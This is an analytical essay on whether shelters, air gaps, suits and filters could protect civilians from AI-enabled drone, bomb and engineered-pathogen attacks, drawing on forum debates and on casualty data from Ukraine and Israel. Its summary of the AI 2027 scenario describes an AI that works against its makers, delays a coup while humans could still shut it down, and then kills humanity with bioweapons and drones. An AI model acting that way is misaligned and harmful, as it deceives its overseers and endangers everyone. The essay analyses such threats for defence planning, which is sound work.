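# Could bunkers, air gaps and physical isolation protect populations against AI-enabled attacks?

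## What is the proposal, and what would it have to withstand?

Civil defence is the protection of civilians against attack and disaster, usually through warning systems, shelters, stores of food and medicine, and equipment such as gas masks. During the Cold War many governments planned or built shelters against nuclear weapons, but few came close to having a place for every resident. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence have since revived the idea as a defence against AI-enabled attacks, meaning attacks that someone plans, scales up or carries out with AI, or that an AI system carries out on its own. The usual examples are swarms of armed drones, engineered pathogens and the hacking of computers that run power and water supplies. Supporters of the idea also hope that AI might expand industry so much that protecting whole populations, which was always too expensive before, would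 become affordable.

### The forum exchange

A compact version of the argument appears in a comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where AI risk is often discussed. The thread follows Michaël Trazzi's post of 18 September 2023, *Israeli Prime Minister, Musk and Tegmark on AI Safety*, a short note on a conversation about AI between Benjamin Netanyahu, Elon Musk, the physicist Max Tegmark and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Two commenters, Chris Leong and Gerald Monroe, argued about whether AI would let a country defend itself. (The attribution of their later comments assumes that they took turns.) Leong suspected that AI gives attackers a massive advantage. Monroe agreed that it favours offence but thought reprisals would limit this advantage, since a small country or terrorist group might do damage but would then be wiped out. Leong answered that AI will spread more easily than nuclear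 or even biological weapons, and that once it has spread widely enough, the threat of retaliation will no longer restrain everyone.

Monroe conceded the point and offered a defence in four steps:

1. Develop general-purpose AI that can control robot bodies.
2. Run many copies of it, and have them drive robots that build more robots.
3. Use the enlarged industry to manufacture bunkers and "space suits".
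4. Use air gaps (computers with no network connection to the outside world) as often as possible, on the assumption that attackers can hack anything.

The bunkers protect against drone swarms and nuclear weapons. The suits protect against biological weapons and "hostile airborne nanotech", meaning microscopic machines that nobody has yet built. People would spend most of their time in the bunkers. Monroe thought all of this was already possible and that the only difficulty was quantity, because there aren't enough resources to dig and equip bunkers for the whole population of the Western world, or to supply everyone with suits.

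Monroe described the shelters as an expansion of what countries did to prepare for nuclear war, meant to let most of the population live through a first strike. He did not expect them to win a war by themselves, and compared them to a submarine loaded with intercontinental missiles. He argued that attacking a weak spot isn't worthwhile for the weaker party if it fails to win at once and its opponent then crushes it. Besides working shelters, the plan therefore requires that the defenders have far more industry than the attacker, that they can find the attacker, and that the attacker wants to avoid being destroyed.

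He wasn't enthusiastic about the result, with people living underground and the wreckage of machine battles littering the surface, but he thought rivalry might leave no choice, as it had with nuclear weapons after 1950. Leong granted that suits might work against pathogens but doubted they would stop nanotechnology. Leong also objected that an AI attacker would attack wherever defenses were weakest.

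### How the parts work

A bunker puts earth and concrete between people and a weapon. Thicker layers absorb more blast, fragments and radiation. But people can only live in a bunker if it has openings for doors, air intakes, drains and cables, and much of the engineering goes into those openings.

Air is the hardest of them to manage, because people need it continuously. The standard solution is positive pressure, in which a fan pushes filtered outside air indoors fast enough to keep the pressure there slightly higher than outdoors. Air then leaks outward through any cracks, so contaminated air can enter only through the filter. Some protective suits and respirators work on the same principle. In an ordinary mask, by contrast, each breath in lowers the pressure behind the mask and sucks air through any gap along the cheek. Positive pressure requires a fan that keeps running and somebody to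 replace the filters.

The "space suits" resemble real equipment called fully encapsulating suits, which enclose the whole body. RAND, the American research organisation, examined a pairing close to the one in Monroe's comment, combining these suits with filtered positive-pressure shelters as a defence against an airborne pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment.

Two measures describe how well a mask, suit or room keeps particles out. The protection factor is the concentration of particles outside divided by the concentration inside. The log reduction expresses the same ratio in powers of ten:

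$$\text{protection factor} = \frac{C_{\text{outside}}}{C_{\text{inside}}}, \qquad \text{log reduction} = \log_{10}(\text{protection factor})$$

A protection factor of 1,000 is thus a reduction of 3 logs. Suppose that the air outside holds 10,000 harmful particles per litre. OSHA's *Assigned Protection Factors for the Revised Respiratory Protection Standard* (2009), a guide from the US workplace-safety regulator, gives the level of protection that employers may expect from each class of respirator, and the rest is arithmetic:

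| Equipment | Protection factor | Particles per litre inside | Log reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half mask | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Full-face mask with filters | 50 | 200 | 1.7 |
| Full-face mask with air from a hose and an escape bottle | 1,000 | 10 | 3 |
| Self-contained breathing apparatus (pressure-demand type) | 10,000 | 1 | 4 |

Leaks matter more than filters, as the same example of 10,000 particles per litre shows. A HEPA filter, a high-efficiency fibre filter, removes at least 99.95% of fine particles in one pass; the American definition, which OSHA uses, is 99.97% at a size of 0.3 micrometres. At 99.97%, a room whose air all comes through the filter has about 3 particles per litre, a protection factor of roughly 3,300. If 1% of the incoming air slips around the filter, it adds about 100 particles per litre, and the protection factor drops to about 97. Positive pressure would improve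 that figure far more than a better filter would.

Taking a protective suit off in contaminated air reduces its protection just as a leak would. Someone whose suit has a protection factor of 1,000, but who takes it off for one minute in every hundred, breathes about 110 particles per litre on average, which lowers the factor to 91. OSHA calls the figure that counts unprotected time an effective protection factor, and it is the figure that matters most for people who have to eat, sleep and wash for months. The values in the table also assume an employer with a continuing programme of fit tests, training and maintenance, which a whole population does not have.

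Neither measure accounts for what a particle does once it is inside. A thousandth of a dose of toxic dust may be harmless, but a pathogen multiplies, and one infected person who walks into a shelter brings it in without passing it through the intake filter.

The air gap is the computer equivalent of the sealed room. In *Air Gaps*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2013) describes it as the physical isolation of a computer or local network from the Internet. He recommended it to people who wanted to stay safe from the US National Security Agency, after he had started working with the documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The name refers to the literal gap of air between the computer and the Internet and is older than wireless networking, so a machine today needs its radios off as well as its cable unplugged. Schneier warned that the method is more complicated than it sounds. One reason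 is that an isolated computer that does useful work, like a bunker, still needs things from outside, and somebody has to carry the data and software across.

### The attack in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, includes an attack that could almost be a reply to the forum plan, although nothing suggests it was written as one. In one of its two endings, called the race, an American company keeps using an AI system despite signs that it is working against its makers, and the system's successors come to run industry and weapons production in both the United States and China. By the end of 2028, special economic zones are producing a million robots a month. This completes the first two steps of Monroe's plan, but the robots build weapons, consumer goods and above all more factories. Nobody is asking for bunkers, because most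 diseases have cures, poverty has ended and the AI looks safe to most people.

In the scenario, the system in charge, Consensus-1, decides in mid-2030 that the remaining humans are in the way of its expansion. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread quietly until almost everyone carries them, and then triggers them. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines".

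The order of events in the scenario weakens both of Monroe's defences. His suits are meant to stop pathogens, but a suit only helps someone who has a reason to put it on, and no alarm sounds until nearly everyone is infected. His bunkers are meant to stop drones, but most people who took shelter before the alarm would have carried the infection in with them. The drones also arrive when no army is left to interfere, so there is no limit on how long they can take to open each door.

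The passage is weak evidence that bunkers fail, though, because it covers them in half a sentence and doesn't explain how the drones get in. Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede that they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than any human, which they liken to predicting the chess moves of a much better player, and they say they are not attached to this particular branch. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the attacker's powers grow enormously in the story while everyone else's stay the same. The passage does provide a hard test case, in which a patient attacker has most of the world's factories and combines its weapons.

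### Three attackers

Most attackers would be weaker than Consensus-1 or would have different goals. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of general-purpose AI, separates malicious use by people from possible loss of control over the AI itself, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. For judging shelters, it helps to divide malicious users further into small groups and states.

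A small group using AI has little money, no arms factories and perhaps a rented laboratory. AI gives it expertise more than material. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the review's 2026 edition, reports that criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. It also reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. How much such help raises the real danger is uncertain, since making such a weapon also involves practical barriers, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. Pathogens and malicious software suit a poor attacker because both can spread without further effort. The group probably has limited patience, because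 police may discover it during any extra month of preparation. Its members also live in the society they attack and are exposed to the same dangers, which restrains most people but not those willing to die. Shelters would have to outlast one outbreak or one wave of hacking, but not a siege afterwards.

A state can afford missiles, laboratories, professional hackers and large numbers of drones all at once, and it can keep a secret programme going for years. *The Four Pillars*, a plan for biological defence, cites the Soviet weapons programme, which engineered a strain of plague resistant to more than 15 kinds of antibiotic, and concludes that a defence must work against any pathogen. A state could also study its enemy's shelters and design its attack around them. But it has cities of its own and a population that can catch what it releases, and it usually has an aim, such as territory or surrender,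 that it couldn't achieve by destroying everything. Monroe's reasoning fits this attacker best, because a state has a known location.

An AI system acting on its own is the hardest attacker to characterize, because its resources could be almost anything. A system hiding on rented servers might have fewer resources than a criminal gang, while Consensus-1 has most of the world's industry, which reverses Monroe's premise about who owns more factories. Such a system could also be extremely patient. Consensus-1 delays for unusually long by human standards, because it loses little by waiting and its chances improve.

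An AI attacker's dependence on people changes over time. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* points out that an AI that still needs humans to run power plants and maintain server rooms is indirectly vulnerable to a biological weapon. One reply is that a superintelligent system could build self-sustaining infrastructure sooner than people expect. *AI 2027* follows the same logic. In late 2027 its AI holds back from an open coup partly because humans could probably still shut it down, and it kills people only after robots can do their work.

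This is a problem for the forum plan, because the self-replicating robots that would make bunkers affordable for everyone would also mean a hostile AI no longer needed anyone alive. Until such robots exist, the AI's need for people restrains it only to the extent that it judges its situation correctly and wants to survive. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion observes that an AI might not fear suicide, and that wars happen when people misjudge their own security.

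### Three standards of success

Monroe wrote at one point of equipping the whole population of the Western world and at another of letting "most of the population" survive. In a country of 100 million, a defence that saved 60% would save most people but leave 40 million dead, and even one that saved 99% would leave a million dead. Meeting the more demanding standard of protecting nearly everyone requires a shelter place for each person (room, air supply and basic equipment) and probably a suit as well. People would also need either enough warning to get inside or to be living there already.

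A more modest standard is that society keeps running. One of RAND's primary recommendations for physical defence against pathogens reflects this standard. It is to stockpile enough elastomeric respirators (reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters) for the vital workforce, the people who must leave home to keep power, water, food and medical care going. Many others might still fall ill or die, but hospitals would have electricity. Protecting nearly everyone doesn't automatically meet this standard. If the whole population shelters underground and nobody runs the power station, the fans that maintain positive pressure will stop when the generators run out of fuel, and the shelters will lose their protection.

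The least demanding standard is that enough people survive, with enough supplies, to rebuild. A few remote, well-stocked shelters might meet it against a small group that can attack only once. If the attacker has factories and a reason to come back, the standard must also include how long people need to survive. In *AI 2027*, for example, preppers and submarine crews survive the pathogens, but drones reach them soon afterwards.

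## Would shelters protect people from drones and explosives?

Explosions injure people mainly through flying fragments and blast. Fragments of steel, glass and masonry travel a long way, but a few tens of centimetres of concrete or packed earth stop most of them. Blast is a pulse of high pressure that knocks down walls and damages lungs, and a buried room with a strong door keeps most of it out. Heavy bombs are harder to resist because they penetrate earth or concrete before exploding, so much of their energy goes into the structure instead of the open air.

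Engineers compare explosions of different sizes with a scaling law:

$$Z = \frac{R}{W^{1/3}}$$

Here R is the distance from the explosion and W is the mass of explosive. Two explosions produce roughly the same peak pressure at distances where Z is the same. The small quadcopters that both armies in Ukraine fly into their targets usually carry about a kilogram of explosive. A large aircraft bomb carries 1,400 kg. The cube root of 1,400 is about 11, so the bomb produces the same pressure at about 11 times the distance.

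Small drones penetrate the ground far less than large bombs do. A 3 kg drone flying at 30 metres per second hits with about 1,350 joules of energy. A three-tonne bomb arriving at 200 metres per second hits with 60 million joules, over 40,000 times as much. The drone breaks up on the surface, and its charge digs a shallow hole in the soil. Some drones carry anti-tank warheads, which make a deep but narrow hole that doesn't bring down a buried roof. An attacker could send hundreds of drones at the same spot, but flying one through the door would be easier.

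A shelter's openings need particular protection. The door has to stay open while people arrive, and a drone can follow them in. To deal with this, designers put two doors in sequence with a bent corridor between them, and add exits some distance away. Air intakes need valves that close under blast, but a drone that cannot get through an intake can still wreck it or the fan behind it. These measures don't protect people who haven't reached the shelter yet.

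Nuclear weapons follow roughly the same scaling law, but a shelter's protection against them depends almost entirely on its distance from the explosion. If a weapon explodes at ground level close to a shelter, the crater or the violent ground movement around it will destroy any affordable structure. Several kilometres away, the same shelter may protect people well. An ordinary Swiss shelter withstands a pressure about one atmosphere above normal, roughly three times what destroys most houses. A weapon eight times as powerful would destroy such shelters out to only twice the distance. Survivors would then have to wait for the radiation from fallout to weaken. It drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. Shelters could save a great many people from near misses, but not from an attacker with enough warheads to aim one at each shelter.

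### Drones and bombs in Ukraine

Small drones have become much more dangerous to Ukrainian civilians. Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN monitors cited in UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). In the first half of 2026, they killed 418 and injured 2,437, according to UN figures in Dengi.ua's *Drone and Missile Attacks* (2026). The average rose from about 10 deaths a month to about 70. July was the worst month up to then, with 111 deaths and 710 injuries. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) describes a threat to cars, yards and the roads between towns. Shelters can protect people from this threat only if they stop going to these places.

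*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports that the toll from short-range drones had fallen to 68 dead and 380 injured by October. Glide bombs, which are heavy aircraft bombs fitted with wings and a guidance kit, killed 92 and injured 331 that month. About 22% of civilian casualties from glide bombs died, compared with 15% for short-range drones, but the figures don't show who was indoors.

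Underground shelters can fail against heavy bombs. On 2 November 2026 Russian forces bombed an underground school in Komyshuvakha, a settlement in south-eastern Ukraine, where residents had gathered for humanitarian aid. Two weeks later the Ukrainian authorities put the toll at 72 dead and four missing, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). The mission itself had confirmed that dozens of the dead were civilians. Russia's Defence Ministry said its forces had attacked military units in the area, but IBTimes UK's *At Least 31 Dead After Russian Bombs Strike Ukrainian School Building* (2026) describes that claim as unverified. Four of the dead were police officers who had been helping residents reach the shelter.

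The school was about seven metres underground, in a type of shelter meant mainly to protect against radiation. Vadym Kushnikov, a military analyst quoted in BNT News' *Трагедията в Комишуваха* (2026), said the reinforced concrete in such shelters is 40 to 60 centimetres thick. The Russians used at least nine guided bombs, including the three-tonne type, which carries 1.4 tonnes of explosive. Kushnikov explained that smaller bombs can strip away the earth over a roof so that the next bomb does more damage. He thought the shelter would probably have survived a single three-tonne bomb. He said this within two days of the attack, so it is an informed guess.

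Bad workmanship doesn't seem to explain the collapse. Interfax-Ukraine's *Підземну школу в Комишувасі збудували за єдиним проєктом* reports that Ivan Fedorov, head of Ukraine's reconstruction agency, said the school met every building standard, but that nobody had designed the country's underground schools to withstand a bomb that size. His agency is responsible for such projects, so he has a reason to say this, but Kushnikov's account agrees with his.

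To break through a shelter with bombs, an attacker needs military aircraft and has to fly them close enough to release the bombs. Russia can do this, but a small group with AI and a workshop almost certainly can't, so its drones would have to get in through an opening in the shelter.

### Inside and outside shelters in Israel

Israel's two recent wars with Iran tested shelters against ballistic missiles, whose warheads are far heavier than a small drone's. Iran launched 525 of these missiles in June 2025. Between 50 and 60 hit populated areas, and eight caused civilian deaths, according to Alma Center's *Summary of Iran-Israel War on the Israeli Front*. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026) counts 33 civilians killed and about 3,500 injured.

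At least six of the 33 died in safe rooms, the reinforced rooms inside many Israeli homes. Two were in Petah Tikva, where a warhead of several hundred kilograms hit their building. *Army says safe rooms still best against Iranian missiles* (Fabian, 2025) reports that the army continued to tell people to use safe rooms. In Beersheba, a missile went through an outer wall and into two safe rooms, and an army investigation described by Israel National News found that all four victims were probably in those rooms. Midway through the war, when 24 people had died, the army said that most casualties had occurred outside protected areas (Israel National News, *Home Front Command*, 2025).

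In the 2026 war, Iran launched about 550 missiles at Israel and 90 hit the country, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion* (2026). The army counted 24 dead and 683 wounded on the home front, according to the Jerusalem Post. The deadliest impact was in Beit Shemesh on 1 March, when a missile destroyed a synagogue and split open the public shelter attached to it. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, records nine deaths and cites a report that two were inside the shelter, one at its entrance and six outside. Most of the roughly thirty people in the shelter survived, according to a Haaretz investigation summarised by Israel National News (2026).

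According to JNS's *Over 20 wounded by Iranian missile strike near Beit Shemesh* (2026), a police commander in Beit Shemesh concluded that shelters and reinforced rooms do not withstand direct hits. A direct hit did wreck the shelter there, but if two of the roughly thirty people inside died, about 93% survived. This is only one case, and a different angle of impact could have killed everyone inside. We can't calculate a better survival rate from national death counts without knowing how many people near each impact were inside shelters and how many were outside.

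The cluster missiles of 2026 are the closest wartime comparison to a drone swarm, since each one scatters many small explosives over a wide area. They made up 64 of the 90 impacts. According to Israel Hayom, the army says that none of them killed anyone inside a protected space. The army has an interest in saying so because it tells people to take shelter, but the physics of small charges would lead us to expect the same result. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot or a computer can steer a drone towards a door, while cluster munitions fall unguided.

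Israelis also had warning, since missiles from Iran take around ten minutes to arrive. Some people still didn't reach a protected space in time, including a man from Nahariya who Ynet says was killed by a Hezbollah rocket. *Operation “Roaring Lion”*, a bulletin from the Israeli ambulance service Magen David Adom, counts 1,323 people hurt on their way to shelter, nearly all lightly and three fatally, compared with 594 killed or injured by missile fire. The State Comptroller of Israel (2025) complained that millions of Israelis had no shelter at all. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour from a truck one kilometre away arrives in 36 seconds, so a shelter mostly protects people who are already inside it.

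### What AI adds to a drone

Most small attack drones still have a human pilot, who watches through the drone's camera and steers by radio. Defenders can jam the radio. AI can let a drone fly without a radio link, but some piloted drones already avoid jamming without AI by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable. The larger change is that autonomous drones don't need pilots, so an attacker could fly a thousand at once with only somebody to launch them, instead of about a thousand pilots.

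| Ability | In use by late 2026 | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without a radio link | Software that flies the last stretch after a pilot has chosen a target | Long searches through streets and buildings without a pilot |
| Target recognition | Tracking of a vehicle or person that a pilot has picked | Drones that find and choose people themselves |
| Coordination | Large raids that people plan and direct | Swarms of thousands that divide up targets and adapt to defences |
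| Loitering at exits | Repeated attacks on one site under human control | Drones that land, wait and attack whoever comes out |

The middle column depends heavily on what armies and manufacturers report about their own weapons. Outsiders can rarely tell from a video whether a person or a program chose the target.

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum article on falling weapon costs, supports the right-hand column. It argues that onboard navigation would make jamming unreliable and force defenders to shoot drones down one by one. Large swarms could then attack the weakest part of the defence. The article also suggests that drones could be as small as bumblebees, since bumblebees can fly. Drones that size could enter a shelter through much smaller gaps, although a proper air filter would stop them. These are arguments about what engineers could build, and the article offers no evidence that anyone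 has built it.

Telling friend from enemy and soldier from civilian is a hard problem on the battlefield. An attacker who wants to kill whoever is there doesn't have to solve it, so autonomous drones for massacres could arrive sooner than ones an ordinary army would want to use.

### Shooting drones down

Shelters only need to protect people from the drones that air defences miss. In June 2025 Iran launched more than 1,000 drones at Israel. Israel and its allies intercepted 982, and one hit a populated area, according to Alma Center, which puts the interception rate at 99% for drones and 86% for missiles. These were large drones that spent hours crossing other countries, in view of radar and fighter aircraft. A small quadcopter that takes off a few streets away and flies below the rooftops is much harder to intercept, and debris or a missed shot in a city can hurt people below.

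Price is the other difficulty. An Iranian Shahed, the long-range drone that Russia also builds, costs around $35,000, and a Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million. If a Patriot had brought down each of those 982 drones, the defenders would have spent $3.9 billion against a raid that cost about $35 million. Israel used cheaper methods for many of them. Ukraine has gone further and developed interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, which is less than a Shahed but more than a $500 quadcopter. A defender may still reasonably spend more than the drone cost if it would have destroyed something more valuable, but the defender can run out of interceptors.

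Even a 99% interception rate lets 10 drones through out of 1,000, and 10,000 out of a million. The fictional economy of *AI 2027* builds a million robots a month, so it could supply the larger attack. Combining interception with shelter multiplies the protection. If interceptors stop 99% of drones and shelters protect people from 90% of the rest, one drone in a thousand does harm, which is 3 logs of protection. This calculation assumes that the two defences fail independently, but an intelligent attacker would try to make them fail together, for instance by attacking when most people are outdoors.

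### Blank's case for going underground

Steve Blank, an entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer, makes the fullest recent argument for building underground in *Nowhere Is Safe*, written after the 2026 war with Iran. He argues that cheap drones have put everything valuable on the surface at risk, including refineries, data centres and desalination plants. During the war, Iran destroyed American aircraft parked in the open. The United States built its air defences for tens or hundreds of expensive targets, and thousands of cheap drones can overwhelm them. It is now spending tens of billions of dollars on cheaper ways to shoot drones down, but not on moving vital assets out of reach.

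Blank wants shelters that are stronger than nets but faster to build than concrete bunkers, which take years. Nets are quick and cheap, and Ukraine had hung about 500 miles of them over roads, with a goal of 2,500 miles by the end of 2026. He proposes tunnels 15 to 30 feet down. Machines would bore them, or crews would assemble them from precast segments in a trench and cover them with earth. Drones couldn't see into such a tunnel or fly in through a window, and he thinks it would survive anything short of a bunker-busting bomb. His main evidence is Gaza, where he says Israel had destroyed only about 40% of the tunnels after two and a half years of war, despite controlling the air and the ground.

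The underground school at Komyshuvakha is evidence against the last part of this. It was about 23 feet down, in the middle of Blank's depth range, and a series of large conventional bombs destroyed it. A bored tunnel might have done better than a school built in a pit, because the ground above it is undisturbed, but the precast version would be similar to the school. Gaza's tunnels are also a poor model for public shelters. They survived largely because Israel had trouble finding them, whereas everyone in a town has to know where the shelter is.

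Blank writes mostly about soldiers, aircraft, fuel and command posts, and his argument is stronger for those than for civilians. Spare parts, unlike people, can stay in a tunnel for a year without food. He recognises that an air base under attack depends on a system of protected taxiways, cables and exits, and the same is true of a city. A reader of his essay commented that underground armies will have to surface eventually, and wondered whether they would last more than a few minutes when they did.

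### Could drones be weapons of mass destruction?

In a separate debate, forum users concerned about AI disagree about whether drone swarms could kill as many people as a nuclear or biological weapon. The argument in favour is that a carrier could release thousands of small autonomous drones near a city. Some would attack people in the street, and others would look for open windows and doors. Those that found nobody would land and wait, like landmines. After the first hours, survivors would be trapped indoors without food or medical help, and rescuers couldn't reach them.

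Several objections concern range and delivery. Small drones can fly for less than half an hour, so an attacker has to bring them close to the target. Drones delivered by ballistic missile would have to survive re-entry, which would make them far more expensive. Air defences can detect large carrier aircraft and shoot them down, as Israel's record against Shaheds suggests. That leaves trucks and shipping containers, and one critic expected border controls to improve if the threat became serious. But Blank recounts how Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web used containers to smuggle 117 drones into Russia, where they destroyed bombers on the ground. That was a state intelligence operation against parked aircraft. A swarm meant for a whole city would need far more vehicles, which would give police more chances to notice.

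Other critics doubted that terrorists would use drone swarms, because they have simpler ways to kill people in crowds, and water and power systems are easier targets than individuals in their homes. Reliable autonomous software also needs long testing, which is hard to do in secret. Supporters replied that states will develop the weapons and that finished weapons then spread, as Shahed drones spread to the Houthis in Yemen. One commenter suggested that weak states would find swarms most useful for deterrence, because they could threaten terrible retaliation without nuclear fallout.

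The objections about delivery are good if the attacker is a small group acting in the next few years. They are much weaker if the attacker is a neighbouring state, and they hardly apply to an AI system that already runs factories inside the country it attacks, because it would not need to smuggle anything in.

### What each side would pay

A rough calculation shows how far shelters change the economics. Suppose that:

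- an autonomous drone costs $1,000, and one in four gets through and reaches a different person;
- a heavy glide bomb costs $50,000, and destroying a shelter takes nine, as many as Russia dropped on Komyshuvakha;
- a shelter place costs $5,000.

All of these are round assumptions, and they leave out the attacker's aircraft, trucks and staff.

| Where people are | Attacker's cost per person reached | Cost of reaching a million people |
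|---|---|---|
| In the open | $4,000 | $4 billion |
| In shelters for 75 | $6,000 | $6 billion |
| In shelters for 15 | $30,000 | $30 billion |

Shelter places for the million people would cost the defender $5 billion. Large shelters that can't withstand heavy bombs barely raise the cost of an attack, because they gather so many people under one roof. Small, scattered shelters raise it more than sevenfold compared with attacking people in the open. The real increase is probably smaller, because this estimate assumes nine bombs for each 15-person room, which is probably more than an attacker would need. With three bombs per room, the attacker would pay $10,000 per person. Small shelters also cost the defender more per place, because each needs its own door, fan and filter.

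The result depends on the attacker. A group without aircraft can't use glide bombs, so shelters would protect everyone inside with the door shut. But such a group also has little money. With $4 million it could reach 1,000 people in the open, and spending $5 billion to protect them would cost $5 million per person spared, even if the attack were certain. Shelters against drones alone are therefore poor value for a country whose only likely attackers are small groups. They make more sense for a country next to a hostile state, or if the same rooms protect against other dangers.

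### Siege

Drones can trap people in a shelter without breaking into it. A shelter for 200 people might have four exits, and an attacker who keeps one drone at each can confine everyone inside for as long as the attacker can replace the drones. Today that takes pilots and a steady supply of batteries. Drones that could land and wait by themselves would need far fewer of both, though unlike mines they would stop working once their batteries ran down. The defenders' best response is a force outside that can clear the exits, which is another reason shelters depend on an army that is still fighting.

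After the bombing at Komyshuvakha, drones struck rescuers three times, according to *Russia drops three-ton bomb on underground school where Ukrainians warmed up* (Mukhina, 2026). One hit a rescue truck, and about an hour later another struck as crews were towing the truck away. *Russia Killed 72 in Airstrikes on Ukrainian Aid Hub*, from UNITED24 Media, an outlet run by the Ukrainian government, reports nine further strikes on the site during the two-week search. People who survive the first explosion but are trapped in a damaged shelter can therefore die if further strikes delay their rescuers.

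An attacker can also target what a shelter depends on instead of the shelter itself. In the first quarter of 2026, Russian strikes damaged important parts of the power grid in at least 17 Ukrainian regions, and millions of people had electricity for only a few hours a day, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *Report on the use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (2026). The United Nations in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that in January this left homes without heating or water while temperatures stayed below freezing. Such damage is possible even when defenders stop most of the drones. *AI and Cheap Weapons* reports that Russia once knocked out a third of Ukraine's grid in a week although only a fifth of its drones survived.

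People in a sealed shelter can't open a window when the ventilation fan stops, as Ukrainians could during a blackout. If there is smoke or something more dangerous outside, they have to either stay and breathe the air left in the room or leave and risk being attacked by drones.

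## Could masks, filters and early detection stop an engineered pathogen that spreads between people?

A shelter's thick roof doesn't protect people from an infection they carry inside. Attackers who have no aircraft or missiles might still be able to release a pathogen. How many could do so depends partly on how much AI helps people who lack laboratory skills.

### How much AI helps an attacker

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. Half could use large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers add to block dangerous requests.

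In the trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. People with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, and the best estimate is that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

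The models in the trial are now old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect. AI already helps a lot with work that needs no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet.

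Experts disagree about how much protection the remaining laboratory work provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak barrier because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. Researchers quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* think that having instructions is very different from being able to follow them, and add that the equipment and materials cost tens of thousands of dollars. That cost would stop many individuals but few organised groups.

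Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses two thresholds for this danger. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold but judges, with some uncertainty, that it falls short of the higher one. Biology experts who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, and none rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic is judging its own product, and MCNAIR, which published an outside review, notes that the verdict depends heavily on tests run by people.

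Safeguards on public models reduce the danger, but not reliably. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the public version of Anthropic's newest model, blocks most biology research tasks. But Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 the company said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development. Lianhe Zaobao reports five such cases. These users were trained researchers, so a trial with beginners is a poor guide to how much AI could have helped them.

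Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI system has started a biological weapons project by itself.

### Why filters work against unknown pathogens

Vaccines and antibiotics act on particular molecules, which an attacker may be able to change, but a filter catches particles whatever genes they contain. Large particles hit the filter's fibres because they can't follow the air as it bends between the fibres, while air molecules knock very small particles about until they drift into a fibre. Particles of roughly 0.3 micrometres get through most easily, which is why the American HEPA test uses that size. A good filter catches anything larger or smaller at least as well.

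An attacker could still design a pathogen that spreads more easily. Infected people might exhale more of it, it might survive longer in the air, or a smaller dose might infect someone. But people can exhale only a limited amount, and an infectious dose can't be smaller than one particle.

Pathogens can also enter through food, water and broken skin, but these routes are easier to protect. People can wait to drink until they have boiled their water, for example, but they have to breathe continuously. Wealthy countries have largely stopped epidemics of waterborne disease, while respiratory diseases still cause pandemics there.

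Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a nuclear attacker can get through no matter how much the defender spends. He doesn't think this is true of biological attacks, where some surprisingly affordable measures could at least give defenders more time.

### The four pillars

Snyder-Beattie's plan for biological defence has four parts, which he calls pillars:

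- protective equipment, mainly masks;
- "biohardening", which means putting physical barriers and sterilisation into buildings;
- detection systems that can find a pathogen without knowing in advance what it is;
- vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures, which scientists develop once they have identified the pathogen.

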